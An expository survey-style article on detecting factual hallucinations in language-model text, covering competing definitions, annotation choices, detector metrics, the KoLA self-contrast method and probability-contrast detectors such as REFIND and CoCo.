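# Detecting factual hallucination in free-form text generated by language models

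## What counts as a factual hallucination in free-form text

A *factual hallucination* in free-form text is a statement presented as fact that is false or invented, judged against the world. Examples include a wrong birth year, a court case that never took place, and a book that nobody wrote. Language models, which write by assigning probabilities to pieces of text, sometimes produce such statements in fluent biographies, encyclopedia entries, news summaries and legal memos. These errors are hardest to catch in free-form text because the model writes at length from its training alone, and the reader has no source document to compare with the output.

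### How a fluent continuation goes wrong

The *prefix* is the opening text that a model receives, and the *free completion* is what the model writes from the prefix alone. The model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary; the software picks one, usually by weighted chance, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a completion w₁ … wₙ after a prefix p is therefore a product:

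P(w₁ … wₙ | p) = P(w₁ | p) × P(w₂ | p, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | p, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

No factor in this product measures whether the text is true. After "She was born in", the name of a city is a likely token and a verb is not, and the sentence is grammatical whichever city the model samples. The city then becomes part of the context for every later token, so a wrong birthplace can lead the model to name a wrong school too.

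Training makes true statements more probable if they appear often and in consistent wording in the training text. When the correct fact is rare or its wording varies, a false continuation can be more probable than the true one, according to the review of earlier work in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026). In a small demonstration in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a plausible title for Kalai's dissertation, but none gave the correct title or year.

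Their explanation is statistical. Take a collection of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and use the model as a classifier: a statement passes as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

err ≥ 2 × err_class − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the rate at which the model generates errors, err_class is the rate at which the classifier misjudges statements, |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures miscalibration, which they argue is small after the first stage of training. For birthdays |V|/|E| is tiny, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Other people's birthdays don't help the classifier pick out the right one, so it errs often, and the generator must too. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model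 should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

The bound applies to arbitrary facts and to models that have completed only that first stage. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* and found no statistical reason for errors on facts that tend to appear more than once in training text, such as the titles of books and articles. Models have nonetheless been notorious for inventing such titles, so rarity cannot be the only cause of hallucination. In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) searched training text for the sources of errors and found that when models misstated where US senators had studied, the correct answer was often in that text.

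Later training can teach a model to decline to answer. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) asked models questions beyond their knowledge and counted wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct. The share was 98–99% for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini but 3–4% for the small GPT-5 models. Rates of "I don't know" on questions probably overstate how careful the same models are in free text, because a model has much less room to express ignorance once it has written "She was born in" in a biography.

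### The world, the document and the training data

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to machine translation, where it first meant output unrelated to the source sentence. In summarization it came to mean anything the source did not support, even if true. With general-purpose models it also came to mean false claims about the world, but the older sense is still used. Suppose a model is given a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call this reply a hallucination because the passage doesn't support it, though someone who works on open question answering might not, since it is true.

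*Factuality* is agreement with the world, and *faithfulness* is agreement with a supplied document, whether or not the document is true. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, treat failures of either as hallucination. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, object that this mixes up two problems. They define a hallucination as output inconsistent with the training data (*extrinsic*) or with the input (*intrinsic*), and treat factuality as a separate matter that requires an authority outside the model. For example, if a model with training data up to September 2023 says the latest Summer Olympics were held in Tokyo, its answer is now false, but Bang and colleagues do not count it as a hallucination because it is consistent with the training data.

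In *A Glitch in the Matrix?*, Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023) distinguish a *factual* answer, which completes a true statement, from a *grounded* answer, which follows from the text in the prompt. Their dataset, Fakepedia, consists of paragraphs that imply falsehoods, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. In that example, "Rome" is the grounded answer and "Paris" is the factual one.

| What the model writes | True of the world? | Agrees with the document? | Agrees with the training data? |
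|---|---|---|---|
| The latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo (data end in 2023) | No | None supplied | Yes |
| The 2024 Olympics were in Paris, after a document that puts them on Mars | Yes | No | Yes, if the data reach that far |
| The Eiffel Tower is in Rome, after a Fakepedia paragraph | No | Yes | No |
| Details of a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist | No | None supplied | No |
| A nonexistent software package whose name occurs in the training text | No | None supplied | Yes, at least as a name |

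HalluLens and Fakepedia use conflicting terms for the second row. Monea and colleagues would call "Paris" factual but ungrounded. They deliberately avoid the word "hallucination", though they grant that ungrounded answers fit its older, source-based definition. Bang and colleagues would call the answer an intrinsic hallucination that happens to be true. Monea and colleagues also kept only facts that an older model, GPT2-XL, could already recall, so in Fakepedia the truth always matches the model's memory, unlike in the Olympics example.

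HalluLens and HALoGEN differ on the last row. In HALoGEN, Ravichander and colleagues sort errors into three types: the correct fact was in the training data (type A), the data contained a false statement or one the model took out of context (type B), or the data contained neither (type C). Of 29 nonexistent packages that Llama-3-70B tried to import, 21 appeared in a public corpus used as a stand-in for its training data. Ravichander and colleagues count these as hallucinations. In HalluLens, Bang and colleagues exempt any content that some part of the training data supports, which would seem to excuse a falsehood copied from the web. Their standard is also hard for outsiders to apply because few developers publish their training data, so Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a proxy, assuming that most models have trained on it.

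A text can be faithful to its source document and still be false. Models' tendency to follow documents that contradict the facts has changed over time. In 2023, without an instruction to rely on the paragraph, GPT-4 Turbo gave the paragraph's false answer for 1% of the basic Fakepedia items, and Mistral 7B did so for 90%. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), the models followed a contradicting document at least 95% of the time in nearly all conditions where the document was presented alone. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models documents that argued for wrong answers to questions the models could answer correctly without help. Most responses adopted the document's answer, except on one dataset of overtly counterfactual claims, and only about a third flagged the conflict.

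Liu and colleagues propose that anyone who uses the term "hallucination" should state the reference world, what part of it the model has access to, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. For a free completion, the choices are fairly natural: the reference is the real world, the model has access only to the prefix, and the real world takes precedence over the model's memory. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reserve the term for confident errors, so "I am not sure, but maybe Leeds" would not qualify even if wrong. In their audit of papers with "hallucination" in the title, only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error.

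### One passage, several verdicts

Suppose a model receives the prefix "Clara Venn was" and completes it as follows. Venn is an invention.

> Clara Venn was born in Leeds in 1931. She studied chemistry at Manchester and joined the Harwell laboratory in 1962. As a girl she filled a notebook with drawings of clouds. She lived a quiet and luminous life.

Suppose the best record of her life is an obituary. It confirms that she was born in Leeds in 1931 and studied chemistry at Manchester, so the opening sentence is true. It gives 1957 as the year she arrived at Harwell, which contradicts the date in the next sentence, though the rest of that sentence is correct. It doesn't mention her childhood, so we can't tell from it whether the notebook existed. The closing sentence is a matter of style and contains nothing to check.

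The passage contains six small factual claims: born in Leeds, born in 1931, chemistry at Manchester, work at Harwell, arrival in 1962, and the notebook. The notebook claim is the hardest to score. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, label such a claim *undetermined*, as opposed to *supported* or *contradicted*, and researchers disagree about whether to count it as a hallucination. Liu and colleagues count only false claims, which gives one hallucination in six. The HALoGEN score counts every claim that the verifier does not support, which gives two in six. The biography's error rate is therefore 17% or 33%, depending only on whether the notebook claim counts.

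The line between style and factual claims is also unclear. *VERISCORE* (2024), a method for scoring long texts, skips advice, fiction and subjective opinion. But *AFaCTA* (2024) points out that "MIT is one of the best universities in the world" can express a feeling or make a claim that rankings could confirm, unlike a description of someone's life as "luminous", for which no ranking exists.

### Where to put the mark

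Annotators can mark the error about Harwell at several sizes, and the size affects what a detector has to do.

Token-level labeling gives each token a 0 or a 1, as in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026). This is precise but can be odd. If "1962" is the wrong year and the model's vocabulary splits it into "19" and "62", the first half is still correct. A *span* is a continuous stretch of text, and annotators have to judge where it starts and ends. One might mark "1962", while another marks "joined the Harwell laboratory in 1962". Belikova and Rykov compared 6,280 pairs of differing annotations and found that in 22% of them, one annotator's marks lay inside the other's. They also give an example of a single prediction whose score ranges from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the annotation marks characters, words, entities or sentences.

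An *atomic claim* is a short statement of one checkable fact, such as "Clara Venn joined Harwell in 1962". Atomic claims are easy to compare with evidence, but extracting them requires rewording the text. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) notes that this breaks the link to the original tokens, and instead labels entities in the original text. The coarsest method gives the whole passage one verdict. If one false claim is enough to count the passage as hallucinated, Venn's biography gets the same verdict with a single error as it would if it were entirely wrong.

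### Scores for detectors

Many detectors rely on *entailment*, meaning that one text supports another. An entailment model classifies whether one text supports a second, contradicts it or does neither. Given the obituary and the claim about 1962, it might return scores of 0.02 for support, 0.95 for contradiction and 0.03 for neither, so the verdict would be contradiction. These verdicts can be wrong. Ravichander and colleagues checked 100 claims from summaries by hand and agreed with their automatic verifier on 91%.

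A detector's *precision* is the share of the claims it flags that are really false, and its *recall* is the share of all false claims that it flags. If a text has 16 false claims and a detector flags 10 claims, 8 of them really false, its precision is 0.8 and its recall is 0.5. The field also uses both terms to score the model that wrote the text, and the two uses are easy to confuse. When Bang and colleagues report precision for long answers, they mean the share of the model's own claims that Wikipedia supports. Their recall@32 divides the number of supported claims by 32, so that a model cannot score well by writing one safe sentence. A model that writes 20 claims, 16 of them supported, also has a precision of 0.8 and a recall@32 of 0.5.

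Precision and recall depend on the detector's threshold for flagging an error. *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen error higher than a randomly chosen correct item, and random guessing gives 0.5. For example, if two false claims score 0.9 and 0.4 and two true claims score 0.6 and 0.1, the false claim scores higher in three of the four pairs of one false and one true claim, so the AUROC is 0.75.

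*Rank correlation* measures how closely two measures agree on the order of items, from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical orders. Spearman's version, when there are no ties, is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. If human readers rank four passages 1, 2, 3, 4 from worst to best, and a detector ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4, then Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.8. A detector can score well on this measure and still be useless for finding a wrong date in a sentence, because it only has to order whole passages.

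### Three views on detection

Researchers disagree about what evidence a detector should use. One view is that it should compare what the model wrote freely with what the same model writes from the same prefix when given the facts. Another is that only evidence from outside the model can establish whether a statement is true, so a detector should break the text into claims and check each against an encyclopedia, a database or the web. A third is that the model's uncertainty indicates errors, and that a detector can find it in token probabilities, in disagreement among repeated answers, or in internal activations, which can be read with a small classifier called a probe.

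## Comparing what a model writes freely with what it writes when given the facts

One way to check a free completion (T) is to have the same model write the passage again with the relevant facts, called the *foreknowledge* (K), in its prompt, and then compare the two texts. The second text is the *knowledge-grounded completion* (T_k), and the comparison is called *self-contrast*. If the two texts largely agree, the model probably invented little in T. If, for example, T describes peace talks where T_k describes a death in battle, the model probably invented the talks.

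The method seems to come from *KoLA* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of world knowledge from Tsinghua University. KoLA has 19 tasks at four levels: memorizing, understanding, applying and creating knowledge. The levels are based on Bloom's taxonomy, a ranking of learning goals that teachers use. Self-contrast belongs to the "creating" level, where a model continues a narrative with events that are new but reasonable, given how it began. This is a looser standard than factual truth, since some of the narratives are fiction and facts about the world don't determine what happens next in them.

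Yu and colleagues wanted an automatic score because both usual methods had drawbacks. Human judges can tell whether new content is reasonable, but they are slow and expensive. Software can compare T with the *reference continuation* (R), the human-written text that followed the prefix, but the result also depends on how closely the model's style resembles the human author's.

### From an article to two completions

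The procedure starts with a narrative text. Yu and colleagues chose history, news and fiction because a good continuation of a narrative mostly consists of plausible next events, which annotators can list. Their Wikipedia articles came from MAVEN, a dataset with the events already marked. They also collected 1,000 news articles and 1,000 works from the fan-fiction site Archive of Our Own, all from the 90 days before mid-April 2023, so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. They avoided politics, filtered out explicit and violent fiction, and kept 250 texts of each kind as candidates.

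They then divided each chosen text into a prefix and R, and 21 annotators described the events in a fixed format. Each event has a *trigger* (the word that expresses it), a type from a list of 159, and *arguments* (phrases for who did it, to whom, where or why). In one example, the prefix covers Baltimore police's arrest of Freddie Gray, his death in 2015 and the suspension of six officers. The first event in K has the trigger "charges", with the prosecutor Marilyn Mosby as agent, the six officers as the people charged, and the medical examiner's finding of homicide as the reason.

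The annotations average 58 events and 235 arguments per article. Agreement between annotators, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.62, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Quality checkers sent back a third of the work in the first round and 9% in the second. For the news and fiction, software proposed the events first. The same software found about 73% of the events on MAVEN. The annotators' instructions were to correct or delete its proposals, and didn't mention adding events it had missed, so K is probably incomplete for some of these texts.

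Each model then wrote two completions. For T, the prompt contained the prefix and an instruction to complete it. For T_k, the prompt also contained the list of events and an instruction to "make sure to contain all the events provided". Yu and colleagues set the *temperature*, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each token, to 0. At this setting the software always takes the most probable token, so differences between T and T_k should come from the change of prompt.

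Each completion could be at most 256 tokens long, or a little under 200 words of English. If even half of the average article's 58 events came after the prefix, a model could hardly fit them all in, whatever the instruction, and T_k would have to leave some out.

### The Battle of Evesham

Yu and colleagues illustrate the method with a passage about Simon de Montfort, the Earl of Leicester, who led a rebellion of English barons. According to the prefix, the future King Edward I defeated de Montfort and the barons near Evesham on 4 August 1265.

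In R, de Montfort has controlled the royal government, but several allies desert him and Prince Edward escapes from captivity. He has to fight an army twice the size of his own, the battle becomes a massacre, and he dies. K reduces this to four events: close allies desert de Montfort, Prince Edward escapes, de Montfort fights the royalists at Evesham, and he is killed.

The model writes T from the prefix alone. In T, Edward's forces outmaneuver the rebels, and his victory leads to negotiations that give the barons more say in government and prevent further conflict. The text is fluent and sounds like history. Yu and colleagues identify the negotiations as a hallucination because nothing in the reference corresponds to them.

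T_k contains no negotiations, and it gives the defection, the escape, the engagement and the death in that order. But it wrongly implies that de Montfort's death caused the rebels' defeat. In R, the battle had already turned into a massacre before he died. Giving the model the events therefore doesn't guarantee that it will connect them correctly, which is why the full KoLA score has a separate term for this.

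A reader can see immediately that T and T_k disagree about how the rebellion ended, but Yu and colleagues needed software to measure such disagreement for thousands of pairs of texts.

### Measuring the overlap with ROUGE-L

They used ROUGE-L, a measure that Lin, in *ROUGE* (2004), developed for comparing automatic summaries with human ones. It depends on the *longest common subsequence* of two texts, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both in the same order. Other words may come in between. If L is the length of this series, m is the number of words in the reference text and n the number in the text under evaluation, then

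precision = L/n  recall = L/m

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2L/(m + n)

Precision here is the share of the evaluated text's words that match, and recall is the share of the reference's words that match. Neither measures the share of false claims that a detector catches. In the summarization contests for which Lin tested ROUGE-L, only recall counted. KoLA uses F1, which weights precision and recall equally and gives the same result whichever text is the reference. That suits a comparison between T and T_k, since neither is a human standard for the other.

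In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". The sentence "police kill the gunman" shares three of four words in order and scores 0.75. "The gunman kill police" has the opposite meaning and scores 0.5, because only "the gunman" counts. Lin also points out the weakness that when two matching fragments appear in the wrong order, only one of them counts. "The gunman police killed" therefore also scores 0.5, although it contains both "the gunman" and "police killed".

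ROUGE-L matches words without weighting them by importance, so it can penalize an accurate paraphrase far more than a factual error. For example, suppose the reference for an invented chemist, Clara Venn, is "She joined the Harwell laboratory in 1957". A sentence that differs only in giving the false date 1962 shares six of its seven words with the reference and scores 0.86. The true sentence "In 1957 Venn became a researcher at Harwell" scores 0.27.

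### One author for both texts

This sensitivity to wording is the best reason for comparing T with T_k instead of R. If two models are equally accurate about history, but one writes like an encyclopedia and the other like a novelist, the first will share more phrases with an R taken from Wikipedia and get a higher score. Self-contrast compares each model's text only with other text from the same model. If the model's vocabulary, sentence length and tone stay similar when it receives K, they should have little effect on the comparison. The remaining differences should mostly be between the events that the model made up and the events that happened.

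T_k estimates what the model would have written if it had learned the facts. No human reference can provide this estimate, because R is what a Wikipedia editor or a journalist wrote, and a model may write something else for many reasons besides not having learned the facts.

Yu and colleagues state this advantage more confidently in their introduction than in their definition of the metric. In the introduction, they write that the metric "eliminates the influence of writing styles". In the definition, they claim only that style is highly likely to stay consistent between the two completions, which minimizes its influence. The weaker claim is easier to defend because the two prompts differ in more than the knowledge they provide. The model continues a text freely under one prompt and has to cover a list of facts under the other, and it may write differently in each case.

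Self-contrast is also practical because it needs only the model's text, so it works with commercial models that hide their token probabilities and internal activations. It doesn't require splitting the text into atomic claims or running an entailment model on them. Annotators describe the events once, and the same descriptions can be used to test any number of models. Event annotation cost Yu and colleagues about $400 per three-month round.

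The annotation requires someone to know what really follows the prefix, so self-contrast in this form suits testing models on prepared texts. A reader who has just received a biography from a chatbot has no K to supply unless they first look up the facts.

### Three comparisons, averaged

The KoLA score for creating knowledge combines the self-contrast with two other comparisons:

x = avg(sim(T, R), sim(T, T_k), sim(T_k, R))

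Here sim is the ROUGE-L F1 of two texts. The Evesham passages are short enough to score by hand. If we ignore capital letters when matching words and count a possessive "s" as a word, T has 36 words, T_k has 50 and R has 59.

| Comparison | Longest common subsequence | Score | Intended purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| T and R | 4 words | 0.08 | Overall resemblance to the human text, including style |
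| T and T_k | 9 words | 0.21 | Whether the freely invented events are reasonable |
| T_k and R | 18 words | 0.33 | Whether the model can connect given events into a story |

The average is 0.21. Yu and colleagues keep sim(T, R), the conventional measure, because it covers knowledge beyond events, such as descriptions and background. However, style and fluency also affect it, so they add the other two terms to give more weight to events.

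The self-contrast term, sim(T, T_k), is new. A high value is supposed to mean that the model, given only the prefix, produced events consistent with the human reference. In the Evesham example the value is low, at 0.21, as it should be for a text that invents a peaceful settlement. However, the nine matching words are "de", "Montfort", "Edward" (twice), "a", "to" and three possessive endings. None of them describes an event, so no part of the score comes from shared events.

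The last term, sim(T_k, R), covers mistakes like the one about de Montfort's death, where the model has the right events but gets the relationship between them wrong. Its value of 0.33 is the highest of the three, partly because K gives the model some of R's vocabulary. "Defection", "close allies" and "killed" all pass from R through K into T_k. In the Freddie Gray example, an entire clause about the medical examiner's report is identical in K and R.

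Averaging also helps because a model that ignores K will write the same text twice, making sim(T, T_k) equal to 1 however much of the text is invented. Yu and colleagues call this "evaluation collapse" and include the other terms to prevent it. Averaging reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the model in the Evesham example had ignored K and repeated T exactly, it would have scored (0.08 + 1 + 0.08)/3 = 0.39, nearly twice what it gets for using the facts. In general, a model scores higher by ignoring K unless using it would make sim(T, T_k) + sim(T_k, R) greater than 1 + sim(T, R), and no model in the published results comes near that.

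The published leaderboard doesn't match the formula either. On the Wikipedia task, the three terms average 29.8 out of 100 for BLOOM, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and 23.9 for GPT-4. Standardizing these results can't change their order, yet on KoLA's standardized scale, BLOOM scores 11.8 in the first round and GPT-4 scores 44.8. The leaderboard's figures fit a version of the formula in which sim(T, T_k) is subtracted instead of added. Subtraction would penalize a model for writing similar texts with and without K, whether it ignored K or got the story right unaided.

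### The human ratings

The benchmark has two knowledge-creating tasks with 95 test items each. One uses the Wikipedia narratives and the other uses the newly published news and fiction. The first round, in June 2023, covered 21 models, from small open ones such as GPT-J to GPT-4. A second round in September brought the total to 28.

To find out whether self-contrast agrees with human judgment, Yu and colleagues recruited 14 annotators, all with at least a bachelor's degree, to rate free completions by the 21 models. For each completion, the annotators could see the prefix, T, K and R. They rated T but not T_k, scoring it from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on two criteria. The first was overall quality, including novelty, coherence and fluency. The second was what Yu and colleagues call faithfulness, meaning whether the content was plausible and didn't conflict with the real world. The annotators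 produced about 4,200 ratings, and three doctoral students checked their work.

Yu and colleagues averaged the ratings for each model and compared them with the automatic scores using Spearman's rank correlation. They report two results:

- The correlation between sim(T, T_k) and rated faithfulness was 0.61.
- When they removed sim(T, T_k) from the overall score x, the correlation between x and rated overall quality fell by 32%.

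The first result is the main evidence that self-contrast measures what it should. Taken at face value, it is respectable for a measure as crude as ROUGE-L. Models whose two completions were more alike tended to write more faithfully in the annotators' judgment when writing freely, and Yu and colleagues found this without using software that understands the content of the texts. The second result indicates that the self-contrast term adds information that the other two comparisons lack.

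Both figures are less certain than they look. The correlation was calculated across only 21 models, so the large number of ratings doesn't make it precise. A rank correlation of 0.61 over 21 items has a 95% confidence interval of very roughly 0.2 to 0.8. For the 32% fall, Yu and colleagues don't give the correlations before and after. The drop could have been from 0.50 to 0.34, or from 0.25 to 0.17, in which case even the full score correlated only weakly with quality.

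The ratings have some odd features. GPT-4 had the highest average for faithfulness, at 3.75, but GPT-3 curie, a much smaller and older model, came second at 3.50. All 42 published averages (two for each model) are exact multiples of 0.25. With 4,200 ratings, each average should be based on about 100, so this pattern is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Yu and colleagues may have rounded the figures or averaged them in stages. A larger discrepancy is that the correlation between these averages and the sim(T, T_k) values published for the same models is about −0.1 on each task, not 0.61.

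The annotators were supposed to judge whether T conflicted with the real world, but the evidence on their screen was K and R. If they marked T down for departing from those texts, they were applying the same standard as the metric, and the two would agree to some extent even if the departures were not errors. Yu and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of the automatic score, which may underrate a model that produces reasonable new content that differs from the human version.

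Even if the correlation of 0.61 were reliable, it would apply only to the ranking of models. Yu and colleagues didn't test whether a low sim(T, T_k) identifies the worse of two completions by the same model, or whether the differences between T and T_k show which sentences are false. Someone trying to find the invented negotiations in the Evesham passage would need such evidence.

### Later use of the metric

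Little later work seems to use or change the self-contrast metric. Surveys from the same year mention KoLA mainly as a benchmark. *ChatGPT's One-year Anniversary* (2023), a review of open models, lists it among hallucination benchmarks and mentions its contrastive metrics in a single phrase. *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023) discusses KoLA's test of memorized facts under knowledge completion.

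The most similar benchmark is *UHGEval* (2023), which has more than 5,000 items in Chinese. *UHGEval* also had models continue news articles freely, on the grounds that hallucinations should arise without constraints on the writing. But it annotated the hallucinations in the models' continuations, whereas KoLA's annotators described the events in the human text. This labels each error directly but requires new annotation for every new model's output. Self-contrast doesn't, and perhaps the main reason to revisit it is that it doesn't have to use ROUGE-L. A comparison that looked for conflicting events in T and T_k, instead of shared words, could still use two texts by the same model and would be more likely to detect that one ends in negotiations and the other in de Montfort's death.

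## Scoring the same text with and without the facts

Two texts by the same model can differ in every sentence, so software that compares them has to work out which differences matter. *Probability contrast* avoids this by keeping the text fixed. A scoring model computes the probability of each token in the free completion (T) given the tokens before it, first without the facts (K) in its prompt and then with them. If a token's probability falls sharply when the facts are added, the model would probably not have written that token if the facts had been in its prompt.

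Suppose that "1962", the year in which Clara Venn joins Harwell in her invented biography, is a single token and that a model gives it a probability of 0.30. With her obituary in the prompt, which gives 1957, the probability might fall to 0.02. The main advantage over comparing two texts is that this fall locates the error at the wrong date, whereas ROUGE-L could only lower the score of the whole passage. Scoring also takes less compute, because a model can score every token of an existing text in one pass, while writing a second completion takes a pass per token. However, the facts can also change a word's probability for stylistic reasons, for example if the obituary uses "entered" where T uses "joined".

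### An informed and an uninformed model

Filippova (2020) used an early version of this idea in *Controlled Hallucinations* to look for unsupported statements in training data. The dataset, WikiBio, pairs tables of facts about people with sentences from their Wikipedia biographies. Earlier researchers had found that 62% of the sentences contained information missing from the table. A model trained on such pairs learns to add details that the table doesn't support.

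Fillippova trained two models with the same architecture on the same sentences. The first, LM, saw only the sentence so far, and the second, LMₓ, also saw the table. If the table lists a birth month, LMₓ should put most of its probability on that month, while LM spreads its probability over all twelve. When a sentence contains something that the table doesn't support, LM has the advantage. LMₓ has concentrated on words related to the table, but LM has kept a little probability for anything that often comes next. The score is the share of tokens for which LMₓ predicted something else and LM gave the actual token a higher probability:

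hal(x, y) = (1/|y|) × Σₜ [ŵₜ ≠ wₜ and p_LM(wₜ) > p_LMₓ(wₜ)]

Here x is the table, y is the sentence, |y| is its length in tokens, wₜ is the token at position t, and ŵₜ is the token LMₓ predicted there. The bracket equals 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. In Filippova's example, the sentence describes someone as "a french writer", and the table gives the profession but not the nationality. After "is a", LMₓ predicts "writer" and gives "french" a lower probability than LM does, so "french" counts as unsupported. If the sentence has six tokens and "french" is the only unsupported one, the score is 1/6, or 0.17.

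Filippova sorted the training pairs into five groups by score, added a tag for the group to each table, and trained a new model on the tagged data. To get a faithful sentence from this model, the user gives it the tag of the cleanest group. Human raters judged sentences for 200 WikiBio test items, with three ratings for each. They rated 66% of the new model's sentences as faithful, against 51% for the default model, trained without tags. Both models' sentences covered 4.5 table cells on average, so the new model didn't become more faithful by saying less. Scoring the training data by simple word overlap instead raised the share of faithful sentences to 76%, but those sentences covered only 4.3 cells on average.

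This is indirect evidence about detection, because the raters judged what the new model wrote and nobody checked whether the tokens counted by the score were unsupported. However, one published case suggests that the score tolerates reasonable inferences. A sentence calling Ozren Nedoklan "a yugoslav footballer and manager" scored 0 although the table had no occupation field, since both occupations were easy to infer from his clubs and his years as a manager.

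### REFIND and the context sensitivity ratio

Lee and Yu (2025), in *REFIND at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, applied probability contrast to large language models' answers, using automatically retrieved evidence. They tested REFIND on Mu-SHROOM, a dataset for a competition in marking hallucinated spans. Each item contains a question, a model's answer, the probabilities the model gave its tokens when it wrote the answer, and the spans human annotators marked as hallucinated.

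For each language, Lee and Yu divided Wikipedia into short passages. A keyword-matching formula called BM25 selects the ten passages that best fit the question, and a multilingual language model reranks them and keeps five. REFIND then computes the probability of every token in the answer again, this time with the five passages in the prompt, and divides one logarithm by the other. Lee and Yu call the result the *context sensitivity ratio* (CSR):

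CSR(tᵢ) = log p(tᵢ | D, q, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) / (log p(tᵢ | q, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) + ε)

Here tᵢ is the token, D is the evidence, q is the question, and ε is a constant (10⁻⁸) that prevents division by zero. REFIND marks a token as hallucinated if its CSR is at or above a threshold δ.

Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so the ratio of two of them is positive. It equals 1 if the evidence leaves the token's probability unchanged, exceeds 1 if the probability falls, and lies between 0 and 1 if it rises. Three tokens from the Venn biography, with invented probabilities and without ε, illustrate the range:

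- "1962" falls from 0.30 to 0.02, because the evidence gives another year. Its CSR is log 0.02 / log 0.30 = 3.25.
- "Manchester" rises from 0.30 to 0.90, because the evidence confirms where she studied. Its CSR is 0.09.
- "the", in "joined the Harwell laboratory", slips from 0.99 to 0.95. Its CSR is 5.1.

The last result is a false alarm. The model was almost certain of "the" both times, but log 0.99 is so close to zero that dividing by it gives a trivial change a higher score than the wrong date. Grammatical words are often this predictable, so the problem could occur many times in a paragraph.

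A high CSR means that the evidence made the token less likely. Lee and Yu describe it as a sign that the evidence strongly influences the token, but that doesn't fit the formula. The evidence tripled the probability of "Manchester", yet "Manchester" has the lowest ratio of the three.

Lee and Yu tested values of the threshold δ from 0.1 to 0.4. These are all well below 1, so REFIND flags tokens that the evidence doesn't affect and even some that it supports. A token with a probability of 0.30 without the evidence has to rise above 0.62 with it to avoid being flagged at a threshold of 0.4, and above 0.89 at a threshold of 0.1. In effect, REFIND treats a token as false unless the evidence makes it much more likely. It would flag the claim about Venn's notebook, which the obituary doesn't mention.

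The scores are *intersection over union* (IoU), the number of characters that both the detector and the annotators marked divided by the number that either marked. One competitor, XLM-R, is a multilingual classifier that labels tokens without evidence. The other, FAVA, retrieves evidence and rewrites the answer. Lee and Yu counted the passages it changed as marked.

| Language | XLM-R | FAVA | REFIND |
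|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Czech | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| German | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| English | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Spanish | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Basque | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Finnish | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| French | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Italian | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Average | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

REFIND had the best score in six of the nine languages, and FAVA did better in German, Spanish and Italian. In one example, a model answered that Chance the Rapper debuted in 2011, but a retrieved passage dated his debut mixtape to April 2012. REFIND marked 2011, as the annotators had. Its average IoU of 0.36 is modest, though. If REFIND and the annotators marked equal amounts of text, only about half of the text REFIND marked would match theirs.

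It's also hard to tell how much of this comes from the ratio. A detector that marked every character would get an IoU equal to the share of the text that annotators had marked, but the comparison doesn't include this baseline. With such low thresholds, REFIND may be marking most of the text in many answers. The scores hardly change between thresholds of 0.1 and 0.4 (in English, they stay at about 0.35), which Lee and Yu take as a sign of robustness. But the scores would also be stable if most tokens had ratios above 0.4, because REFIND would flag those tokens at every threshold.

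### Masking the source of a summary

Subtracting one probability from the other avoids the trouble with near-certain tokens. Xie, Sun and colleagues (2021) did this for summaries in *Factual Consistency Evaluation for Text Summarization via Counterfactual Estimation*. They reason that a summarization model draws on both the source document and the language patterns it learned in training. If "green leaves" was a common phrase in its training text, the model may write "green leaves" when summarizing an article about red maple leaves. Their metric, CoCo, estimates how much the source contributed to each word by comparing the word's probability with what it would have been if the source had lacked the relevant content.

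The obvious way to find out is to give the model an empty document. Xie and colleagues found this impractical, since a summarization model has never seen an empty document in training and may give almost every token a probability near zero. They instead masked the parts of the source relevant to the summary's key words, and compared several sizes of mask, from single tokens to the whole document. The score is

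CoCo = (1/|Y′|) × Σ [p(yₜ | X, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − p(yₜ | X′, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)]

where X is the source, X′ is the masked source, and the sum runs over Y′, the key tokens of the summary, such as nouns and verbs. The other tokens stay in the text but don't count toward the score, because conjunctions and the like are so probable that they would dominate it.

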